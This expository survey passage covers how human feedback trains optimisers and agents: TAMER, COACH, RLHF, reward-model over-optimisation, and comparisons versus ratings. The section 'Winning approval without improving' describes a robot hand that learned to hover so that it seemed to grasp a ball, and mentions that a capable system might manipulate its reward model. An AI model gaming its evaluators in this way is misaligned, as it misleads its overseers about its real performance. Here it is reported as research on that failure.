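On the six-input function, the system spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons and 4% of the last quarter. It made this shift without a preset schedule, because comparisons became less useful as measurements accumulated. When comparisons cost as much as measurements, it spent only 3% of the budget on them.

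The combined method did less well when a design's score depended on its worst outcome. On VLMOP2, it finished at 0.78 under this scoring, compared with 0.91 for measurements alone. Haltia and colleagues' statement that their method matched or beat single sources on all benchmarks is therefore too strong.

The method handles random mistakes fairly well. When the comparisons were ten times as noisy, the share of the first quarter's budget spent on them fell from 95% to 31%. But the simulated expert was never systematically wrong. A chemist who mistakenly believes that more salt always helps will give consistent answers, and at first the system will treat them as good evidence. Haltia and colleagues acknowledged that the system can only treat such beliefs as noise, and left a better model of them to future work.

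### Physicists and simulated laser shots

Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) included real experts in their study, *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*. In the kind of fusion they studied, lasers compress a fuel pellet, and the energy released depends on the shape of the laser pulse. A facility typically fires only five to ten shots a day, on a few days a year, so they gave each method ten shots to set five features of the pulse.

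Their system, HL-MBO, adapts CoExBO in three ways. It replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network trained on related tasks, so it can make rough predictions before the first shot. It uses expected improvement instead of the upper confidence bound. Finally, the experts provide hypotheses, which are ranges of settings they consider promising, and the system draws the pairs for comparison only from those ranges, though the search can still try settings outside them.

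Two physicists compared 100 pairs in about an hour, and two experts then chose between the proposed shots. HL-MBO found the best pulse in four shots, while the other methods took nine. The paper reports this as a 44% improvement, though four shots are 56% fewer than nine. One of the other methods used the same kind of network and acquisition function without expert advice, so the advice probably explains much of the improvement.

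The shots came from a physics simulator. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues changed the simulator's physics between training and testing to imitate the gap between simulation and reality, but a real facility could differ in ways they did not anticipate. The result also rests on only five runs. In five other tasks, including the design of molecules and superconductors, a program stood in for the expert. It chose between candidates using their true values plus noise, which most experts could not do.

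To study poor advice, they simulated three kinds of hypothesis: one containing the best candidate, a random one, and one covering the worst part of the search space. With the last kind, HL-MBO still beat CoExBO and in most tasks matched a leading method that uses no advice. This is encouraging, but a bad hypothesis only changed which pairs the expert compared. They varied the accuracy of her comparisons separately, from 50% (guessing) to 100%, so they did not test an expert who was wrong more often than right. In most cases, 75% accuracy was enough for a clear benefit over guessing.

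Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also claimed a no-harm guarantee, meaning that the experts' influence eventually disappears. With their setting of γ = 0.1, that influence may still be as high as 29% at the fifth shot, so the guarantee offers little protection in a session of ten shots.

### A language model as the adviser

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) replaced the human expert with a language model, which can give new advice in every round without getting tired. Its method, LGBO, gives the model a description of the experiment and the results so far. The model then outputs a promising point or region and a confidence score, c, from 0 to 1.

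The system raises its estimates in and around that region before choosing the next experiment. The region's average estimate rises by c times its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 and c is 0.8, the estimate rises by 8. Once measurements have reduced the standard deviation to 1, the same advice raises the estimate by only 0.8. As with ColaBO, advice about a region loses influence as the researchers learn more about it.

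The most convincing test of LGBO was a laboratory experiment on electrolytes for iron-chromium batteries, for which there was no public benchmark the language model could have memorised. Within six rounds, LGBO reached 90% of the best value observed. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed more than ten rounds, as did an earlier method that used a language model to suggest starting points and candidates. LGBO also had the best final results on four tasks built from published data, including concrete mixtures and 3D-printed structures.

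Poor advice slowed the search. When the researchers replaced the model's suggestions with random regions of the same size and confidence in a chemical analysis task, the search started more slowly and spent more rounds exploring. They did not test consistently misleading advice, which could do more harm than random regions because its errors would not cancel out.

The theoretical guarantee for LGBO covers a simpler method, in which the adviser names one region at the start and never changes it. Bad advice then raises the upper bound on regret by an amount that depends on the strength of the advice, while good advice lowers the bound. But the proof that good advice helps assumes that its strength is set by how well it matches the true objective, which nobody knows in advance. LGBO has to rely on the language model's stated confidence instead.

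The model is also instructed to rely on background knowledge over past results when the two conflict. This makes sense after two noisy measurements, but much less after twenty. The model may then keep recommending a region that experiments have shown to be poor, and the search depends on the shrinking standard deviation to limit the harm.

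## Human reward signals and trained reward models

An expert can also give feedback while a system acts, by pressing one key when she approves and another when she disapproves. Each press is a human reward signal, and the system learns from it straight away. In another method, people judge recordings of behaviour, and a reward model trained on their judgements then scores the system in their place.

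Human reward signals and trained reward models are easy to confuse because both turn a person's opinion into a number. But someone who rewards actions directly has to keep watching, whereas a reward model can score millions of actions after she stops giving feedback, including kinds of action she never saw.

### Predicting the next signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method of direct reward called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent, the program that chooses actions, learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the expert would give to action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

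Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all the rewards an action will lead to. TAMER uses only the expert's next signal, because Knox and Stone assumed that the expert has already thought about the action's long-term effects. A chess teacher who praises a sacrifice has looked ahead to what it gains, so her pupil can learn that the move was good without doing the same calculation.

In their experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of features. After a signal h, the program changes the weights by

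η × (h − prediction) × features,

where η sets the size of the step. If the agent predicted 0.2 and the expert gives 1, the weights of the features that were present go up. If she gives no signal, nothing changes, because she may have looked away or gone home satisfied.

Her reactions also take time, and a fast system will have moved on before she presses the key. TAMER therefore shares each signal among recent actions according to the probability that she meant each one. One of the test tasks was to rock an underpowered car up a hill, with a new action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the expert's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which gives these shares:

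| When the action took place | Share of the signal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 37.5% |

Some credit goes to actions the expert did not mean to evaluate, but these actions vary from one signal to the next, so their effects should partly cancel out.

The agent never experiments. Knox and Stone found that it did not need to, because an expert who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until the agent predicts a higher reward for another action. The expert therefore does the exploring, as she does when she makes corrections, so the agent may never try a good action that she does not know about.

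Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, a game in which the player clears lines by fitting falling blocks together. Knox and Stone's instructions told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of real training. By their third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average, while the other learning programs in the comparison cleared five at most. But most people stopped giving signals by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The best of the other programs cleared more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games of practice.

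With the car, agents trained by 19 people did better on average than a well-tuned reinforcement learning program for the first five attempts, and about equally well after that. The agents of the five least successful trainers did somewhat worse than the program. Human signals seem most useful when only a few attempts are practical, as with a real car, and less useful when the agent can practise many times and already has a good fixed objective.

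### Praise for doing better than usual

TAMER works best if the expert always gives the same signal for the same action in the same state. Knox and Stone suspected that the expert would raise her standards as the agent improved, but did not test this.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the passable route, which was safe but too long. People rated its first move on a scale from −50 to 50.

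| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same move |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden area | +9.8 |
| Took the long, safe route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the move when it was an improvement and criticise it when it was not. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human signals resemble the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

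A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a robot can cross a room through a puddle for a total reward of 0, by a detour for 6, or by a direct route for 10. The detour's advantage is +6 for a robot that usually goes through the puddle, 0 for one that usually takes the detour and −4 for one that usually takes the direct route.

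This would explain why people give fewer rewards as an agent learns, because the advantage of a good action falls to zero once the agent always takes it. Tiredness would also reduce the number of signals, but it would not make people criticise an action they had earlier praised.

The ratings match the advantage only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual move has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3. If the ratings had followed the advantage, the dog that had got worse would have received the lowest one, but people rated it slightly higher than the dog that had stayed the same. This difference was not statistically significant. People probably compare the agent with what they want as well as with what it did before.

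MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea. They called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the same acronym as the corrective method described earlier. After a signal f, it changes the policy's parameters by

α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, ∇ gives the direction in the parameters that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A positive signal makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Dividing by the probability gives rare actions a larger change each time, which makes up for how seldom the agent takes them.

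If the signals equal the advantage, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves this for a version in which each signal also affects earlier actions. A real expert can't supply exact advantages, because she would have to know how likely the agent was to take each action, and she can only estimate this by watching the agent.

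The difference from TAMER matters when the size of the signals varies. In one test, MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and gave it many rewards in quick succession. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward, and it immediately moved forward.

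Suppose the robot had learned to expect a signal of 10 for staying and 3 for moving. If the expert then praises staying with a signal of 1, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, because 1 is less than 10. If the prediction falls below 3, the robot moves, even though the expert praised it for staying. Under the advantage method, any positive signal makes staying more likely.

The advantage method also learned five behaviours on this robot in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that combined simpler skills. However, one of the researchers did the training, using techniques the advantage method was designed to support. The result is good evidence that a skilled trainer can use the method, but not that ordinary users would do better with it than with TAMER.

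Each method also needs a setting for the expert's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended the advantage method to deep neural networks, used just over a second. If the setting is wrong, the program rewards the wrong actions.

### When rewards keep an agent from finishing

A simpler approach is to treat human signals as ordinary rewards and let the agent maximise their total. This can fail badly even if every signal is sensible. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, gave the example of an owner who wants her dog to walk along a path into the house and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that only wants biscuits will walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

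Suppose the dog is one step from the door. It gets +1 for going in, which ends the session, −0.2 for stepping back, and +0.5 for stepping forward again. Each reward counts for 10% less with every step of delay. Stepping back and forth for ever is worth

(−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.25 / 0.19 ≈ 1.32.

Going in is worth only 1, so a dog that maximises total reward stays outside. If the owner raises the penalty for stepping back to 0.3, the loop is worth 0.79 and the dog goes in. If the dog values later rewards in full, any net gain per loop, however small, will eventually add up to more than the reward for going in.

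The same signals cause no trouble for the other two methods. A TAMER agent goes in because +1 for going in is higher than −0.2 for stepping back. The advantage method makes going in more likely and stepping back less likely. The owner's signals are harmful only when the agent adds them up, since they make sense as comments on single actions.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people reward in this way. They showed 39 people 24 separate moves by virtual dogs and asked them to respond to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to several treats. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one loop with a net positive reward. About 15 people rewarded moves in the right direction and punished the rest. Another 16 rewarded nearly any move onto the path, even one away from the house. This second pattern could also be a problem for TAMER, because a dog halfway along the path would predict praise for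 moving in either direction.

People slowly reduced their rewards as a dog improved. When a dog had performed the task perfectly for two days of game time, a six-step loop still earned it an average reward of 0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the loop earned an average of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Even then, people still gave clearly positive rewards for correct steps along the way.

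In a further experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs. Two treated signals as messages about which actions were correct, and four maximised total reward. People taught the whole task to the programs that treated signals as messages. The reward-maximising programs learned to stay on the path but tended to collect rewards there instead of entering the house, and people did not reduce the rewards in response. Simulated teachers with better-designed rewards could teach the task to all six programs, so the task was not too hard.

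The reason seems to be that people use rewards to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found something similar for punishment between people. Participants expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Trainers who knew how a reward-maximising program learns might avoid creating loops, but they would then be designing a reward function, which human feedback was supposed to spare them from doing.

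### A reward model in the person's place

Having people reward every action is impractical when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. In the 2017 system mentioned earlier, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and a reward model scored the rest. The paper says the system follows the same basic approach as APRIL and Programming by Feedback.

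Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen features of those systems with neural networks, which can learn their own features but need far more human feedback. They also asked people to compare video clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs. As a result, the system needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier ones but less than ten times as much human time.

Three processes run side by side:

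1. The agent practises, using ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this practice, and a person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model learns from all the answers so far, except for the pairs that nobody could compare.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. It predicts which of two clips a person will prefer from the difference between their totals, using the Bradley-Terry model. If the totals are 5 and 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 95% + 5%, or about 91%. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the assumed error rate on easy pairs is 5%.

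The system averages its three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. On some tasks, choosing clips by how much the models disagreed worked worse than choosing them at random.

The researchers tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agent never saw the tasks' real scores, which the researchers used only to measure how well it had learned. They also removed indirect clues. For example, a simulation normally stops when the robot falls over, and an agent could learn from this that falling is bad without anyone telling it.

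| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the real score |
| Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but often below training on the real score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Worked for much of the game, but changes of background confused the agent |

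Contractors did most of this work, with only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took three to five seconds per answer, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. On many of the games, a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip was about as useful as the contractors with 40% fewer answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which could leave some stages of training with too few answers.

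An agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Q*bert. Short clips of this game can be confusing, so people may not have been able to tell good play from bad. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom scores, but people rewarded it for getting closer to the cars ahead.

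Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so luck may have affected it greatly. The researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflips and the driving. Those behaviours are still the best argument for the method, because nobody had a formula for a good backflip, yet the robot learned to do backflips from less than an hour of comparisons.

A few thousand answers is little data for training a neural network. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used a similar reward model, which needed several safeguards, such as adding noise to the images, to keep it from fitting accidental details of the clips.

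Developers of language models later adopted this approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with higher predicted scores.

### When the reward model stops learning

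A reward model is trained on people's judgements, but once developers stop updating it, it is a fixed objective again and new judgements no longer change it.

Suppose a taster has compared blends with up to 40% robusta and has always preferred the one with more robusta. A simple reward model might extrapolate from this and give pure robusta the highest score. In interactive optimisation, the system would serve her that cup, she would reject it, and the system would update the model, whereas a frozen reward model would keep giving pure robusta the highest score.

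Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The agent did badly on many tasks. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies of repeated movements. The early clips showed an agent that could hardly play, so the reward model had learned only part of what counts as playing well. Human error did not cause these failures, because a program made the comparisons with perfect accuracy. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should, in general, give feedback throughout training.

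Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same problem in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, then optimised responses against the smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

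The simplest way to optimise is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest predicted score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

d × (α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The distance d measures how far the chosen responses are from what the language model usually writes. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are made-up values, the formula gives:

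| Responses to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses therefore gives a worse result than choosing from 1,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions on 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted only to existing data.

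Random error in the reward model explains part of the problem. Suppose a predicted score is the response's true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then a response that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better in true quality. Choosing responses by predicted score is still harmless in this case, because a higher score still means higher quality on average.

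Gao and colleagues thought the later fall came mainly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length regardless of quality. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, well beyond the point where length helps.

More comparisons and larger reward models both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and no single expert will give that many answers in a session. The Gaussian processes and weighted sums described earlier can learn from a few dozen comparisons, but only because the designer's assumptions replace the missing data.

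Developers often penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping the training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original model. They warned that this result may depend on the training settings.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons and found a similar rise and fall. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

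*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers a formula that accounts for both the number of comparisons and the amount of optimisation. In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Developers could use a formula like this to decide how hard to optimise with the comparisons they have, though it doesn't account for whether those comparisons are fresh.

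### Whether fresh judgements help

One remedy is to stop at intervals, ask people about the system's latest behaviour and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the true score should rise by

β × d × ln k.

With β = 0.2 and d = 10, two stages add 1.4 to the true score, four add 2.8 and eight add 4.2. Each further gain of 1.4 requires doubling the number of stages. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the one before. Under the estimate, adding stages does not reduce the losses that α captures, such as those from random error.

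*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, again with a reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the newer reward models came closer to the true scores, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was the most reliable method, although it left less room for improvement.

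These results support fresh feedback, but the simulated judge never got tired or changed its standards. Real people can do both, so their answers may be less useful in later rounds. If their aims change during training, though, fresh feedback becomes more valuable, because the system has no other way to detect the change.

A round of RLHF is also much coarser than a round of interactive optimisation, because the language model may change a great deal before anyone judges it again. In Programming by Feedback, the expert judges every new program the algorithm selects, so she can reject a bad one at once. This works only with a small number of candidates, and a language model produces far too many responses for people to judge each one.

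### Winning approval without improving

New human judgements correct a reward model where it differs from the people who trained it. They don't help where those people are mistaken, and a more accurate reward model will reproduce their mistakes more closely.

Gao and colleagues cited a robotic hand from the work of Christiano and colleagues, which learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball. Suppose a hand that really tries to grasp the ball succeeds 60% of the time, and the person can see when it fails. Another hand hovers between the ball and the camera, and this looks like a successful grasp 90% of the time. If she compares one clip of each and guesses when both look equally good, she will prefer the hovering hand with probability

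0.9 × 0.4 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.65.

The reward model learns to score hovering higher than grasping, and reinforcement learning makes the robot hand hover more often. Training favours whatever people prefer, so this can happen without any intention to deceive. Another thousand comparisons of the same kind from the same evaluator will only increase the reward model's confidence that hovering is better. The same can happen with a summary that contains a plausible false claim, if the people who judge it have not read the original.

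Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could not detect this kind of failure because they treated the large reward model's outputs as correct by definition. The 2025 simulations also measured success against a reward model, so they do not show whether repeated rounds would reduce or worsen such failures. Gao and colleagues added that a more capable system might manipulate its reward model, and that the trends they measured might then no longer hold.

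To correct the robotic hand, the system has to change what the person sees. It could film the hand from a second angle, or have the hand try to lift the ball before the clip ends. If hovering without grasping the ball then looks successful only 5% of the time, the person prefers the real grasp with probability 0.78 instead of 0.35, and the system can again learn the task from ordinary comparisons. Similarly, in interactive optimisation, an expert who judges a program by one run can reject only the faults that appear in that run.

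A sensor that measures the ball's height would also reveal the trick. But if that measurement becomes the reward, it is another fixed objective, and the robot may learn to raise the ball without grasping it, for instance by pushing it up a wall.

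## Comparisons, corrections and scores tested side by side

A taster can score each cup out of ten or name the better of two. Experiments suggest that people don't compare cups by first scoring each one, so scores may not be the better data, even though two scores can be converted into a comparison but not the reverse.

### When to compare and when to score

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to estimate a number for every item or to pick the item with the higher number in each pair. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups.

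| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
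| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no right answers, so errors on those tasks are disagreements between people. Comparing led to fewer errors than scoring on every task and took between 27% and 73% as long. But these times are for a whole task, and people who compared pairs probably gave fewer answers. The difference in errors was largest for distances. Someone who can't say how many miles separate Chicago from Denver may still know that they are farther apart than Boston and New York.

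A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so it can be less informative than scoring even if people make fewer errors when comparing. Suppose a taster takes 20 sips of each of two similar blends to estimate the difference in their quality. She can score all 40 sips or compare them in 20 pairs. Let s be the typical error in one score and c the typical error in the difference she perceives between two sips. If the blends are almost equally good, her estimate of the difference has a standard error of about 0.32s after scoring and 0.28c after comparing.

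| Taster | s | c | Standard error, scoring | Standard error, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets what she meant by a 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Keeps to a steady scale | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forgetful taster should compare the blends, while the steady taster should score them. Scoring has a bigger advantage for the steady taster if the blends differ by 2 points, because she will probably prefer the better blend in all 20 comparisons, which shows the order but very little about the size of the difference.

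Shah and colleagues derived a more general result for n answers spread evenly over d items. With enough answers, the average squared error is proportional to d/n for both methods. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how far apart the items are, but not on the number of items or answers. They recommended collecting a few answers of each kind on items with known values and measuring the noise.

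The theorem does not give a usable threshold, though, because its upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. A designer would learn more from testing which method gives better final estimates.

Shah and colleagues measured the error from comparing and from scoring on three of their tasks, combining the answers of five people at a time. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 for comparing and 0.330 for scoring, on a scale from −1 to 1. Comparing also had the lower error for piano notes. Spelling is better described as a tie, although they counted it in favour of scoring. The errors were 0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring, a difference much smaller than the standard deviations between repeats, which were 0.122 and 0.207. Comparing also put the paragraphs in a more accurate order.

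Some of the experiments therefore clearly favour comparisons, but none clearly favours scores. They may understate how well a single expert's scores would work, because some of the error in the combined estimates probably came from people using the scale differently.

### Which pairs, and how many at once

The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies pairs that the designer chooses before any answers arrive. Suppose there are 16 blends and the taster repeatedly compares 15 pairs. If every pair includes the same reference blend, the difference between any two other blends is the sum of two measured margins. If she instead compares the first blend with the second, the second with the third and so on, the difference between the first and last is the sum of 15 margins, and their errors add up.

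They proved that with a single reference item, the total squared error over d items after n comparisons grows in proportion to d²/n, which is the best possible rate. With a chain, it grows at least as fast as d³/n. If the number of blends doubles, keeping the total error the same therefore takes four times as many comparisons with a single reference blend, and at least eight times as many with a chain.

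This is a reason to compare each new demonstration with the best so far, as Programming by Feedback does. That best demonstration serves as a reference, although it changes during the session. The theorem does not cover this case exactly, because the system uses earlier answers to choose its queries. A reference blend that is much better or worse than the rest would be a poor choice, since the taster's answers would nearly always be the same.

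A person can also pick the best of a larger group. Choosing from four blends can provide up to two bits of information, compared with one bit when choosing between two. Shah and colleagues showed that for small groups the error still depends on d and n in the same way, so larger groups improve it by a constant factor at most. They expected noise to increase with group size and cited a recommendation to show no more than seven options, but their analysis does not determine the best group size.

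### Ratings for behaviour that takes time to watch

Comparing two robot runs takes longer than comparing two photographs because the expert has to watch both runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds and each decision takes 3, an expert can rate 18 runs in ten minutes or compare 9 pairs. A rating provides up to 1.58 bits if bad, neutral and good are equally common, and a comparison provides up to 1 bit, so she could provide up to 28 bits by rating or 9 by comparing.

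Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) made a similar case for ratings in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They added that comparing two runs cannot show that both are bad, and cited a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing.

The R4 method uses ratings only to put runs in order. It takes one run from each rating class, ranks these runs by the total reward that its reward model predicts, and penalises the mean squared difference between the ranks and the expert's ratings. For example, if the ratings are 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good, and the model ranks the good run highest but reverses the other two, the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks to calculate how to change the reward model to reduce the penalty.

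The earlier method by White and colleagues pushed the predicted totals of all runs with the same rating towards the same value. R4 lets these totals differ, since one good run may be much better than another. It also lets the rating classes change during training. Early on, when most runs are poor, the expert can use several grades of bad, and the program can merge them once better runs appear.

In tests on simulated robots, R4 matched or outperformed earlier methods that learned from ratings or comparisons. In a study where people rated behaviour on two robot tasks, R4 outperformed White and colleagues' method, which also learns from ratings, and participants reported a low workload. Because both methods used ratings, the study does not show whether the same people would have taught the robots better by comparing behaviours.

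The theory behind R4 also assumes that ratings contain no errors. If an expert divides 30 runs equally among three classes, the ratings imply the order of 300 pairs, and each run belongs to 20 of them. One careless rating can therefore affect 20 pairs, while a careless comparison affects one. Ratings are a good choice when watching takes much longer than judging and the expert can keep her standards steady.

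### Six kinds of simulated feedback

A fair test of feedback types would use the same tasks and learning method for all of them. Metz and colleagues came close to this with simulated feedback in ten environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm, and three with highway driving. The feedback came from the true rewards or from expert programs trained on those rewards.

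| Feedback | What the simulated expert provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two segments |
| Correction | An expert program's run from the same starting point, if it scored higher than the original |
| Demonstration | An expert program's run, which the reward model learned to prefer to random behaviour |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar states and actions |
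| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups of states and actions. For each type of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on the dataset, then used that model to train a new agent without further feedback.

All six types of feedback produced useful reward models when the feedback was perfect. In three environments, agents trained on some types matched the expert programs. In others, such as swimming and four-legged walking, the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually gave the best results, although demonstrations were best for swimming. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments, so the results give no reason to treat comparisons as the default.

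The success of descriptions is the least useful result for designing a system for people. The simulated expert used by Metz and colleagues supplied the true average reward for thousands of combinations of joint positions and forces. A person who could do that would hardly need to teach by feedback, and Metz and colleagues acknowledged that descriptions would be difficult to collect. The study also used the same number of answers for each type of feedback, although correcting 50 steps of movement takes a person far longer than choosing between two clips.

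The corrections also differed from human ones because the expert program replaced the whole segment of the robot's path, whereas a person usually improves one part. The reward model's training data therefore contained many pairs that ranked expert behaviour above poor behaviour and few that compared two mediocre attempts. This may explain why corrections matched the true reward less closely than ratings or comparisons did. Because the program replaced whole segments, the study also provides little evidence about small corrections, such as lowering a mug.

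With noisy feedback, descriptions were the most robust, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, especially with corrections. The researchers suggested that the noise worked like label smoothing and reduced the influence of nearly equal pairs on the model.

The noise levels are hard to compare across feedback types. The researchers added noise to rewards for some types but to actions and states for demonstrations, so the same noise level may not represent equally careless people. They also noted that their method may underestimate errors such as pressing the wrong button.

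All types of feedback did worse with fewer answers, but ratings and descriptions lost noticeably more than comparisons. This matters most for interactive optimisation, where an expert may give only 30 answers. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers drew the smaller datasets from the full ones without recalculating the rating scale or the groups.

A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. On a humanoid walking task, some agents did nearly as well as the experts although their reward models agreed poorly with the true reward. On the four-legged task, agreement was high but the agents did badly. One likely reason is that the researchers measured agreement on recorded behaviour, while a new agent can reach situations that the recordings don't contain. Designers should therefore test both the reward model's accuracy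 and the behaviour that a type of feedback produces.

### Combining them

Metz and colleagues got mixed results from combining types of feedback, even though different types have different errors. They put the predictions of all six reward models on the same scale and averaged them. On a running task, the combination matched the best single type, but on a two-legged walking task it did no better than the average type and sometimes did worse.

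Another method tested gave more weight to models that were more certain. This only works if the more certain models are also more accurate. Suppose one model gives an action a reward of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and another gives it −1 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The second model gets twice the weight, so the combined reward is −0.33. If the second model is wrong, this result is worse than the unweighted average of 0.

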